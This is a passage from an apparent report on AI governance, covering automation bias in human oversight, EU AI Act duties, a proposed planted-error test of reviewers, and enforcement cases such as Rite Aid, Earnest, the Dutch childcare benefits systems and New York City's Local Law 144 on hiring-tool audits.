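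Warning overseers about AI errors helps somewhat. In an experiment on AI-assisted personnel selection, people who knew that the system might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked thoroughly made better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome made no significant difference, which is a problem for any policy that relies on holding overseers accountable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that 93% of warned participants noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that warnings alone are too weak and that people need to see how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

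Explanations of a system's output tended to increase confidence in the system without making decisions more accurate. Heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas on a mammogram helped radiologists only when the AI was right. This is a problem for a law that expects overseers to interpret a system's output correctly.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. In one study, experts adjusted their trust as they saw more of a system's successes and failures, but in another, feedback meant to calibrate people's trust didn't help. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. The doctors could see the results of the treatment, but they kept judging its effectiveness by the AI's labels, even when the treatment did nothing. A credit officer gets worse feedback, because she never learns whether the people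 she refused would have repaid.

Human oversight works only if overseers have the authority to overrule the system, although the evidence for this comes more from cases than from experiments. Robodebt's officers couldn't check the averaging rule's results against evidence the department already had, so training would not have helped them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff with throughput targets. If the target is two minutes a case, an officer who spends 20 minutes on one case to ring the applicant falls nine cases behind.

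Most of this research uses artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Real overseers have more at stake than survey participants. They also handle more cases, are interrupted more often, and have more years to get used to a system that is nearly always right.

### Who has to prevent automation bias?

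Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this leaves open who has to prevent the bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how easily people defer to a machine, are up to the deployer. Yet Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

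Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They think deployers should share the duty for the causes of automation bias they control. Their interpretation is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and a provider could read its duty as requiring only a warning. If the software company warned the bank about automation bias and the bank then gave its officer 400 refusals a day to review, each could still blame the other.

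The law also singles out automation bias, but people sometimes distrust algorithms too much, as the radiologists did. A provider that worries only about automation bias has an incentive to encourage overrides, and mistaken overrides would harm the bank and its applicants.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. One bad decision can't show that the officer was biased, since she might have made the same mistake without the AI. Proving bias usually requires many decisions or an experiment, and somebody has to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who notices this has evidence of unfairness by the provider's standard, but the employer may still consider the outcome fair, and the conclusion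 may be different again under EU discrimination law. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the documentation and check the log's time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions may still apply to a bank that has a human overseer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the credit score was decisive in the lender's final decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a loan refusal can count as automated even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise.

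### How an authority could test oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. For a lender whose staff approve every decision, a test needn't be expensive. A market surveillance authority could ask the bank to do the following:

1. Take old applications and add an error that nobody could dispute, such as counting the same debt twice, so that the model refuses someone it should have approved.
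2. Put one of these in each reviewer's queue every day, among about 240 real cases, without revealing which it is.
3. Mix in old applications that two experts have independently confirmed the model decided correctly.
4. Remove all the test cases before any letters go out.
5. Count how many planted errors the reviewers correct and how many correct decisions they overturn.

The planted errors would take the 42 reviewers less than an hour and a half a day combined. Three working weeks would produce 630 of them, enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within about four percentage points but not to judge individuals. A reviewer who caught seven of her 15 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%, so the bank should use the results to change the workload or the software before it blames anyone.

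False overrides take more cases to measure because they are rarer. If reviewers overturned 10 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example with the 1% model, review would roughly break even at the low end of that range and more than double the number of errors at the high end. The authority could put both measured rates and the model's error rate into the formula above to see whether review does more good than harm.

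The log alone can't show whether reviewers catch the errors. The reviewers who left 149 errors also overrode 149 decisions, or about 1.5% of the total. Reviewers who overturned 149 decisions at random would have the same override rate but leave about 246 errors. But if the log showed an override rate close to zero and 21 seconds a case, the authority would know where to plant errors first. The authority could also have the bank hide the score from reviewers in a random selection of cases. If their decisions changed sharply when they could see the score, those decisions would depend mostly on it.

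Planted errors of this kind test only for mistakes the tester thought of, and a single false application can't test for discrimination. To test for discrimination, and to test lenders that rely on monitoring, the authority could run a drill on a copy of the system. It would add a hidden fault to the copy, such as one that lowers scores for one ethnic group, then replay old applications and time how long staff took to notice and stop the system. At Knight Capital, a drill might have revealed that nobody read the router's error emails.

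## What enforcement finds after an incident

Without such drills, missing controls are usually discovered when an authority investigates an organisation that has already harmed people or broken a rule. Investigators found missing controls at a US drugstore chain, a student lender, a stockbroker and the Dutch tax administration. It is harder than it looks to show that missing controls cause incidents, though lawyers often treat findings like these as evidence that they do.

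### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From at least 2012 until 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software, a type that generally uses machine learning, compared customers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

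The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid in December 2023 and proposed a settlement at the same time. The FTC (2023) didn't explain in its complaint what had prompted the inquiry. Customers' complaints to Rite Aid about false accusations could have drawn its attention. So could a July 2020 Reuters investigation, *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (Dastin, 2020), which found that in New York and Los Angeles the chain had installed facial recognition largely in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods.

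The FTC didn't list its requests for information either, but it evidently obtained vendor contracts, internal presentations, training materials and eight months of detailed alert data. A 2010 settlement over data security also required Rite Aid to keep records of its compliance for five years and give them to the FTC on request. According to the FTC, the company failed to produce some of these records, including documents that called its compliance into question.

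Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy, before or after installing it. Its first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company had rules on photo quality, but staff regularly uploaded blurry pictures, and Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The training was supposed to last an hour or two and mostly covered how to use the software. Rite Aid rarely checked that employees had received it. Alerts usually left out the system's confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

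Company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of them. Even so, they recorded thousands of false matches in those eight months. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a photo of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

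Rite Aid could have found the fault in its own data. In one five-day period, a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. A store in the Bronx uploaded another photo in May 2020, and by July that photo had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. The locations alone showed that something was wrong, even without knowing who the customers were. As at Knight Capital, the company had the records but nobody used them to stop the errors.

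The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed that February, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance system, it must assess the risks in writing, and it must repeat the assessment every year. Operators must receive annual training that covers automation bias and confirmation bias. Rite Aid must also stop using a system if the company lacks sound scientific evidence that the system's results are likely to be accurate. Its chief executive must certify compliance to the FTC every year. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

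### Earnest's credit models

The closest real case to that of the refused loan applicant involves the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office investigated Earnest's lending and targeted advertising using its general powers under the state's consumer protection law. It did not say what specifically prompted the investigation, but in April 2024 it had warned companies that existing consumer and discrimination law applied to AI.

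The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, refers to lending policies, model variables and internal chat messages, so the office had evidently obtained all of these. Earnest's original model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. The settlement's definition of an AI model covers any algorithmic tool for automated lending decisions, including scorecards and machine learning.

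Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than another. Until September 2017, the scorecard included the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents.

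Human overrides at Earnest were a second source of unfairness. Officially, a senior credit officer or a committee had to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 individual underwriters could in practice change both the decision and the interest rate. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and did not routinely record them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results. The credit officer in the loan example needs the power to overrule the score, but at Earnest nobody could audit how that power was used.

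Earnest's refusal letters were unreliable too. Employees had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, and when the real reason wasn't on it, they picked another. Sometimes the software that was supposed to generate the reason failed, and an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its result. A tamper-evident log would have protected these letters from later changes, but it would not have corrected the wrong reasons in them.

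The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate, the college's rank or the green card rule. It also requires an inventory of all lending models that lists each model's algorithm, training and test data, settings, dates of use and test results. For each application, Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision, the price, and whether the borrower later repaid. Most of this would fit in the sample log entry for the refused loan. Earnest must document each lending decision and keep the documents for four years. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

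Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, up to 90 more to correct any problems, and another 60 to report to the Attorney General. It must then report annually for three years. The Attorney General may spend the $2.5 million on affected borrowers but isn't required to. Earnest denies the allegations, and it had stopped using the default rate nearly eight years before it settled.

Enforcement of this kind also depends on politics. *Disparate Impact Lives*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, contrasts the settlement with the US federal government's efforts to end the use of disparate impact as a legal theory. A lender with untested models might therefore face an inquiry in one state but not in another.

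### Interactive Brokers' lending algorithm

Interactive Brokers, a large online stockbroker, borrows shares from its customers and lends them out. It must keep enough shares on hand to cover what it owes its customers. In June 2021 it updated an algorithm that calculated how many borrowed shares it could give back. The new version relied on returns of loaned shares that never happened, so the firm gave borrowed shares back too early and had too few left. Reports of the case describe a software miscalculation and do not indicate that it involved machine learning.

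By December 2021, the error had created or increased such shortfalls more than 800 times, totaling about $30 million, according to Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui (2026), in *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street*. That figure measures the shortfalls, not customer losses. The rule is meant to protect customers if a broker goes bankrupt, and Interactive Brokers did not go bankrupt.

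The settlement with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokers, came almost three years later. Perera (2024) reported it on 24 October 2024 in *FINRA Fines Broker Over Securities Lending Algorithm Issues*. Press reports cover what FINRA found but not what prompted its inquiry or which records it requested.

FINRA found that the firm's written procedures didn't explain how to identify or resolve shortfalls caused by early returns, and that no system detected them. It also objected that the software's supervisor, who led about 20 developers and approved changes to the algorithm, lacked the FINRA registration the role required. This arrangement lasted from January 2021 to December 2023, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $475k fine on Interactive Brokers*, so it continued for two years after the shortfalls ended.

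Interactive Brokers settled the lending case by accepting a censure and a $475,000 fine. It also put registered staff in charge and corrected the algorithm, according to LeapRate's *FINRA Fines Interactive Brokers $475,000*. But another of its automated systems was still approving customers for options trading despite warning signs that such trading might not suit them. That problem lasted from November 2019 to December 2024, and FINRA later fined the firm $650,000 for it, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers*.

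### The Dutch childcare benefit systems

The Dutch case has the best-documented trigger for an investigation. In April 2017 the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), received a tip that the tax administration might be using the dual nationality of parents who claimed childcare benefit. It opened an investigation on its own initiative and published its findings in July 2020. The next month it told the Minister of Finance that it intended to impose a penalty, and asked for evidence of whether and when the violations had ended. The minister accepted the findings in September.

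The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) then missed its own target of announcing a penalty that autumn. Its spokesman told Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, that this was because the AP was short of staff. The AP's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the minister €2.75 million in November 2021, four years and seven months after the tip.

One of the systems was a machine-learning model that the benefits office had run since 2013. It used dozens of indicators to pick out applications likely to contain errors, and staff then checked those applications by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A foreign applicant who also had certain other risk indicators was more likely to face a check.

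The office's staff had added the indicator because of what they found in earlier checks, but the minister admitted that it lacked the proper, objective basis that such indicators need. Annex IV of the AI Act would require a provider to write down the reasons for a choice like this, which might have exposed how weak they were. The office had also searched by nationality when looking for organised fraud, and had kept data on dual nationality that it didn't need. In May 2018 it still held such data on more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

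In April 2022 the AP fined the minister another €3.7 million over the tax administration's fraud blacklist. The blacklist was a database, not an AI system, but staff consulted it when they assessed benefit claims and built risk models (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists the six parts of the fine, including €750,000 for incorrect and outdated entries, €500,000 for poor security, and €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the internal privacy supervisor for advice.

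A report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2023) quotes someone explaining how tips reached the list. If a caller reported that a neighbour had a large car, staff disbelieved it nine times out of ten but registered it anyway. When an investigation cleared the person, nobody updated the entry. Rite Aid's watchlist had a similar flaw, since photos stayed on it after causing false matches.

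The fines didn't require new controls, and they moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. The benefits office had already removed nationality from the model in 2018 and finished deleting the dual nationality data in June 2020. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) later took up the wider problem through closer supervision. In August 2025, its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for checking its automated selection tools. That October, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, discussed the AP's finding that half of the tax algorithms it examined lacked a proper justification. The tax administration thought this was exaggerated, because the AP had only questioned whether the algorithms were lawful.

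The most recent review by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, dates from March 2026, almost nine years after the tip. AP staff interviewed 32 people and examined internal documents. They found improvements, such as a clearer division of responsibilities and binding rules for registering uses of personal data. But the tax administration still had no central overview of what it had done and still had to do to comply with privacy law. Some employees kept legal advice in their own mailboxes or on their hard drives. Managers had introduced a form for reporting unclear responsibilities, but people stopped using it because the problems were too fundamental for a form to resolve. The AP again instructed the tax administration to improve.

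### How missing controls become orders

In the two US consumer cases, the authority turned most of the gaps it alleged into specific duties.

| Gap the authority alleged | Duty in the order or settlement |
|---|---|
| Rite Aid never tested its system's accuracy | Test before use and at least every 12 months, under realistic conditions |
| Rite Aid's staff left most alerts without a recorded outcome | Document any finding that a result was wrong and what staff did because of it |
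| Rite Aid kept photos that had caused many false matches | Review the watchlist monthly and remove any sample linked to two or more errors |
| Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact | Test every year, and again after events such as a model update |
| Earnest's underwriters made exceptions without recording them | Document every such decision and keep the record for at least four years |
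| Earnest's compliance officer never received certificates that company policy required | Set up an oversight team with a named chair, and report to the Attorney General |

An order like this imposes an advance duty on a single firm. Earnest must now test its models every year, even if they never treat anyone unfairly again, while a competitor that nobody has investigated is under no such order. Supporters of liability may like this because the duty falls only on firms with a record of problems. Supporters of advance duties can reply that the controls came years too late for the people they would have protected.

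FINRA and the AP imposed fines and let the organisations choose their own corrections. The later trouble at Interactive Brokers and the tax administration suggests that this may not be enough, but specific orders can also fail. Rite Aid's 2010 settlement required a documented security programme and an outside assessment every two years. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had nevertheless approved some high-risk vendors after only a conversation and had failed to keep proper written records. The new order requires more documentation and an annual certificate from the chief executive, which Knight Capital also had.

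### Do missing controls cause incidents?

Sallis and colleagues, lawyers who advise financial firms, conclude from the cases they review that "these were not technology failures—they were governance failures". Several of the cases support that reading, but a collection of incidents can't establish it because it excludes firms that lacked the same controls and had no incident.

Suppose that 1,000 deployers use similar systems and 700 of them lack an important control. In one year, 14 of those 700 (2%) and 3 of the other 300 (1%) have an incident. An authority that investigates all 17 incidents will find the control missing in 14 of them, or 82%. If the control made no difference, the share would still be about 70%, because 70% of all deployers lack it. To judge whether the control reduces incidents, the authority needs to compare the 82% with the 70%, and it can't learn the second figure by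 investigating incidents.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Even if controls had no effect, an authority that looked at 17 incidents would have about a one-in-five chance of finding controls missing in at least 14 of them.

Investigators may also judge controls more harshly when they know that something went wrong. If a bank samples 200 decisions a day and misses a fault, they may conclude that it should have sampled 400, even if 200 had seemed careful before. Other incidents never reach an authority, which is more likely where nobody keeps records. The table shows how these two effects could distort the result.

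| Situation | Incidents where the authority finds missing controls | Other incidents | Share with missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls halve the risk | 14 | 3 | 82% |
| Controls make no difference | About 12 | About 5 | About 70% |
| Controls make no difference, but hindsight makes three of the five firms that had them look inadequate | About 15 | About 2 | About 88% |
| Controls halve the risk, but half the incidents at firms without them stay hidden | 7 | 3 | 70% |

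Hindsight can make a useless control look more important than one that halves the risk. Effective controls can also look useless when incidents stay hidden. Rite Aid, for example, had no way to count its own errors because it didn't track false matches.

All four organisations lacked controls, but this is only weak evidence that controls reduce risk. In the example, four incidents picked at random would all involve missing controls 46% of the time if controls halved the risk, and 24% of the time if they made no difference. The way authorities choose their cases weakens the evidence further, because an authority that finds good controls after an accident has little reason to pursue a settlement.

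The proceedings didn't test the claim either. A broker that lacks the required procedures breaks FINRA's rules whether or not this causes a loss. The FTC did allege that Rite Aid's failures caused harm or were likely to, but the company settled before trial. Of the four organisations, only the Dutch ministry is known to have admitted the violations.

### Following the error step by step

Better evidence comes from tracing an error through the system to see whether the missing control would have stopped it. For example, the Bronx photo produced about 1,000 alerts. Rite Aid's staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of them, about 30 at most, and every recorded outcome was a false match. Under the monthly review that the FTC later ordered for other biometric systems, two recorded errors would have been enough to remove the photo. Even with Rite Aid's poor record-keeping, it would probably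 have been removed by mid-June.

The link is just as direct at Two Sigma, an investment firm discussed in Sallis and colleagues' review. According to the SEC, the firm discovered in March 2019 that many employees could change the settings of its live trading models without approval. Employees warned the firm about this, but it left the access open for years. One employee used that access to make unauthorised changes to 14 models, and some funds earned about $165 million less than they otherwise would have.

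Brex Treasury, another firm in the review, is a less certain case. It trained a machine-learning model on venture-backed and mid-sized companies, then used it to screen small businesses applying for accounts. The firm lacked adequate procedures for testing the model, and it approved hundreds of potentially fraudulent accounts. A test on small businesses might well have exposed the weakness, but fraudsters also get past properly tested models.

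Some of the gaps that authorities criticised may have had little to do with the harm. A detection system would have helped Interactive Brokers, because the shortfalls recurred for about six months. Registration might not have, since a registered manager could have made the same mistake about loan returns. Earnest didn't need a statistical test to know it was refusing people without green cards, because somebody had written that rule on purpose. A duty to justify the rule could have stopped it, as with the Dutch nationality indicator, but only if whoever read the justification was willing to reject it.

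This method is also vulnerable to hindsight bias. Investigators have a stronger case when the organisation had already identified the problem, as Two Sigma had, or when its own records would have triggered the control, as at Rite Aid.

### The missing comparison

To find out how much controls reduce incidents in general, researchers would need data on deployers that have had no incident as well as on those that have. The data would have to meet several conditions:

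- Assessors rate each deployer's controls before any incident, or without knowing which deployers have had one.
- Researchers look for incidents equally hard everywhere, for instance by re-examining a random sample of decisions at every deployer.
- The comparison allows for the number of decisions, the type of use and the size of the organisation, because a lender that scores three million people has more chances to go wrong than one that scores 300.
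- Something other than good management determines which deployers have the controls, since a well-run bank may both keep better logs and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. An authority could come close by inspecting deployers in random order and requiring the controls at each one, using those not yet inspected as a comparison group. Otherwise, researchers could compare places with and without a duty, as Bennear did for pollution planning laws. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 leaves time to measure a baseline before the duties apply.

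Incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. Researchers would have to follow the 1,000 deployers in the example for nearly five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1%. It would be cheaper to start from the incidents. For each one, an authority could inspect several similar deployers that had not had an incident, using assessors who didn't know which deployers had had one. In the example, deployers without controls outnumber those with them by 14 to 3 among the incidents, and by 686 to 297 among the rest. The first ratio is about twice the second, which correctly suggests that missing controls double the risk.

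The size of the effect matters as much as whether it exists. If controls cut the annual risk of an incident from 2% to 1%, 100 deployers have to adopt them to prevent one incident a year. Record-keeping and human oversight cost an estimated €12,154 a year per system, according to the Commission's 2021 cost study, so preventing one incident would cost about €1.2 million. That is little compared with the harm of another Robodebt, but a lot to pay to prevent a few wrongful refusals.

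Once the rules apply, the serious incident reports required by Article 73 of the AI Act will give authorities evidence of which controls were missing when an incident occurred. For comparison, authorities would also need to know how many deployers lack the same controls but have never had an incident to report. To learn that, they would have to inspect organisations where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

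## Can regulators find missing controls before harm?

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare test of whether regulators carry out such inspections. Since July 2023 it has required employers to have automated hiring tools tested for bias every year and to publish the results, whether or not a tool has harmed anyone. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months, describes it as the first in the world to require this of commercial hiring software. The law doesn't require event logs or human oversight, so it is better evidence about enforcement than about those two controls.

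### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, using machine learning or simpler statistical methods. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the employer's three main duties:

- hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias each year;
- post a summary of the latest audit on a website;
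- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very low ratio.

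A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

The law also puts its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. Employers and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data. The AI Act deals with this by placing the documentation duties on the provider.

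### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The researchers had picked 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

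The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The missing documents don't show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit may not use a hiring tool, or may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may also send its notices only to people who apply, and the students didn't apply. The researchers call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the firm can tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

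The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students started looking.

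Employers have a good reason to hide a low ratio, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use it against them in court. City rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the ratios from published audits for this reason.

A year later, published audits were still scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but that figure is hard to interpret for the same reason.

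### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

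The 17 are potential violations, and a closer review might clear some of them. But these were the easiest cases for the department to check, because academics and a civil liberties group had already identified the companies and the audits were online. The 32 companies didn't include employers that had published nothing. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

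The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. It told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows this and the department rarely tries it. The Comptroller is probably right, at least about published audits, since the department's review of the 32 companies began with published research.

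The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for its staff, proper tracking of cases, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. Separately, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

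The department refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is circular, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose helpline loses most of them, wouldn't see widespread non-compliance if it existed.

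### Why complaints don't reveal missing audits

A rejected job applicant, like the refused borrower, sees only the rejection. To complain under Local Law 144, she has to know that the employer used a tool, that the law required an audit, and that the employer hadn't published a proper audit. Even then she gains little, because the law doesn't let her sue.

The notice is supposed to solve the first problem, but an employer that breaks the law can leave it out. Suppose an employer gets 10,000 applicants a year and has never had its tool audited. If it does post the notice, perhaps one applicant in ten reads it, and one reader in 100 looks for the audit and calls 311. If a quarter of those calls get through, as in the Comptroller's test, the department has about a 92% chance of receiving at least one complaint during the year.

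If the employer doesn't post a notice either, and only one applicant in 1,000 learns about the tool some other way, the chance of a complaint reaching the department falls to about 2.5%. An employer that breaks both rules is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that breaks only the audit rule. Only the share of calls that get through comes from real data, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

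Small employers are hard to catch in either case. With 200 applicants a year and a notice on its website, the employer in this example would have about a 5% chance of attracting a complaint that reaches the regulator.

### The expected penalty

An employer that cares only about money will comply if compliance costs less than the fine it can expect for not complying:

*C* < *p* × *f* × *d*

Here *C* is the annual cost of compliance, *p* is the chance that the city detects the violation and fines the employer that year, *f* is the daily fine, and *d* is the number of days the city counts. Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts all year can cost the employer up to $547,500.

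The table assumes that compliance costs $20,000 a year.

| Days the city counts | Daily fine | Total fine | Chance of a fine needed to make compliance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | $1,500 | $547,500 | 3.7% |
| 365 | $500 | $182,500 | 11% |
| 30 | $1,500 | $45,000 | 44% |
| 30 | $500 | $15,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |

Because the fines accrue daily, a modest fine can grow large, but only if the city counts from the day the violation began. If the city counts from the day it notifies the employer, the employer can wait for that notice before ordering an audit. The law also doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Counting by applicant would make the fines very large for a large employer.

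The city's detection rate seems to have been far below any of these thresholds. Suppose that 1,000 employers were using tools without a proper audit. The department reviewed 32 companies in two years, or 16 a year, and found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. At those rates, an employer's annual chance of detection would be 16/1,000 × 1/17, or about 0.1%, and the largest expected fine would be about $515. For employers that published nothing, even this estimate is too high, since the review left them out.

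Raising the fine would be a clumsy solution. At a 0.1% chance of detection, the maximum annual fine would have to exceed $21 million before spending $20,000 on compliance made financial sense. Random inspections would work better. If each one reliably exposed a missing audit and led to a full year's fine at the top rate, only 37 inspections a year would make compliance worthwhile for all 1,000 employers. But the city has no list of employers that use these tools, so it would have difficulty finding them.

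Legal risk from the audit raises the cost of complying. If an employer expects that publishing a low impact ratio will cost it $100,000 in lawsuits on average, compliance costs $120,000 rather than $20,000, and the city would have to catch about 22% of violators each year to make complying cheaper than violating. Unlike the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's model, which preferred not to look for faults, this employer may know about the fault and prefer not to publish it.

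The same inspection rate also affects large and small firms very differently. Under the AI Act, a bank that could be fined up to €60 million would find it worthwhile to spend €12,154 a year on record-keeping and human oversight if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of the maximum fine. A small vendor that could be fined up to €120,000 would need a chance of about 1 in 10. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance of a fine would have to be higher for the spending to be worthwhile.

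Some employers comply for reasons other than fear of fines. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers in New York that avoided hiring tools altogether even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, since no law requires employers to publish audits of the human recruiters who screen them instead.

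### New York's own AI

In April 2025, New York's Comptroller found that state agencies were largely on their own in regulating their use of AI (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*). The finding is discouraging because government agencies answer to the same public authorities that set the rules, so they should be easier to inspect than private employers.

In 2026 the Comptroller's staff followed up on a 2023 audit that had found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at New York City agencies, including the police and the education department. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and started assessing the risks of its tools, but some of the assessments were voluntary. It still had no complete inventory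 of the AI its agencies use and no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

The city relies on agencies to report their own tools. It replied that its annual report in March listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just that they are using more AI.

An auditor could roughly estimate how many AI tools are unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose agencies report 60 tools, purchasing records show 50, and 30 are on both lists. The agencies have reported 30 of the 50 purchased tools, or 60%. If they report other tools at the same rate, their 60 tools are 60% of a total of about 100. The two lists contain 80 different tools, so about 20 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a free tool that an employee started using without permission is likely to be missing from both.

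City law required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and handle public complaints. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work.

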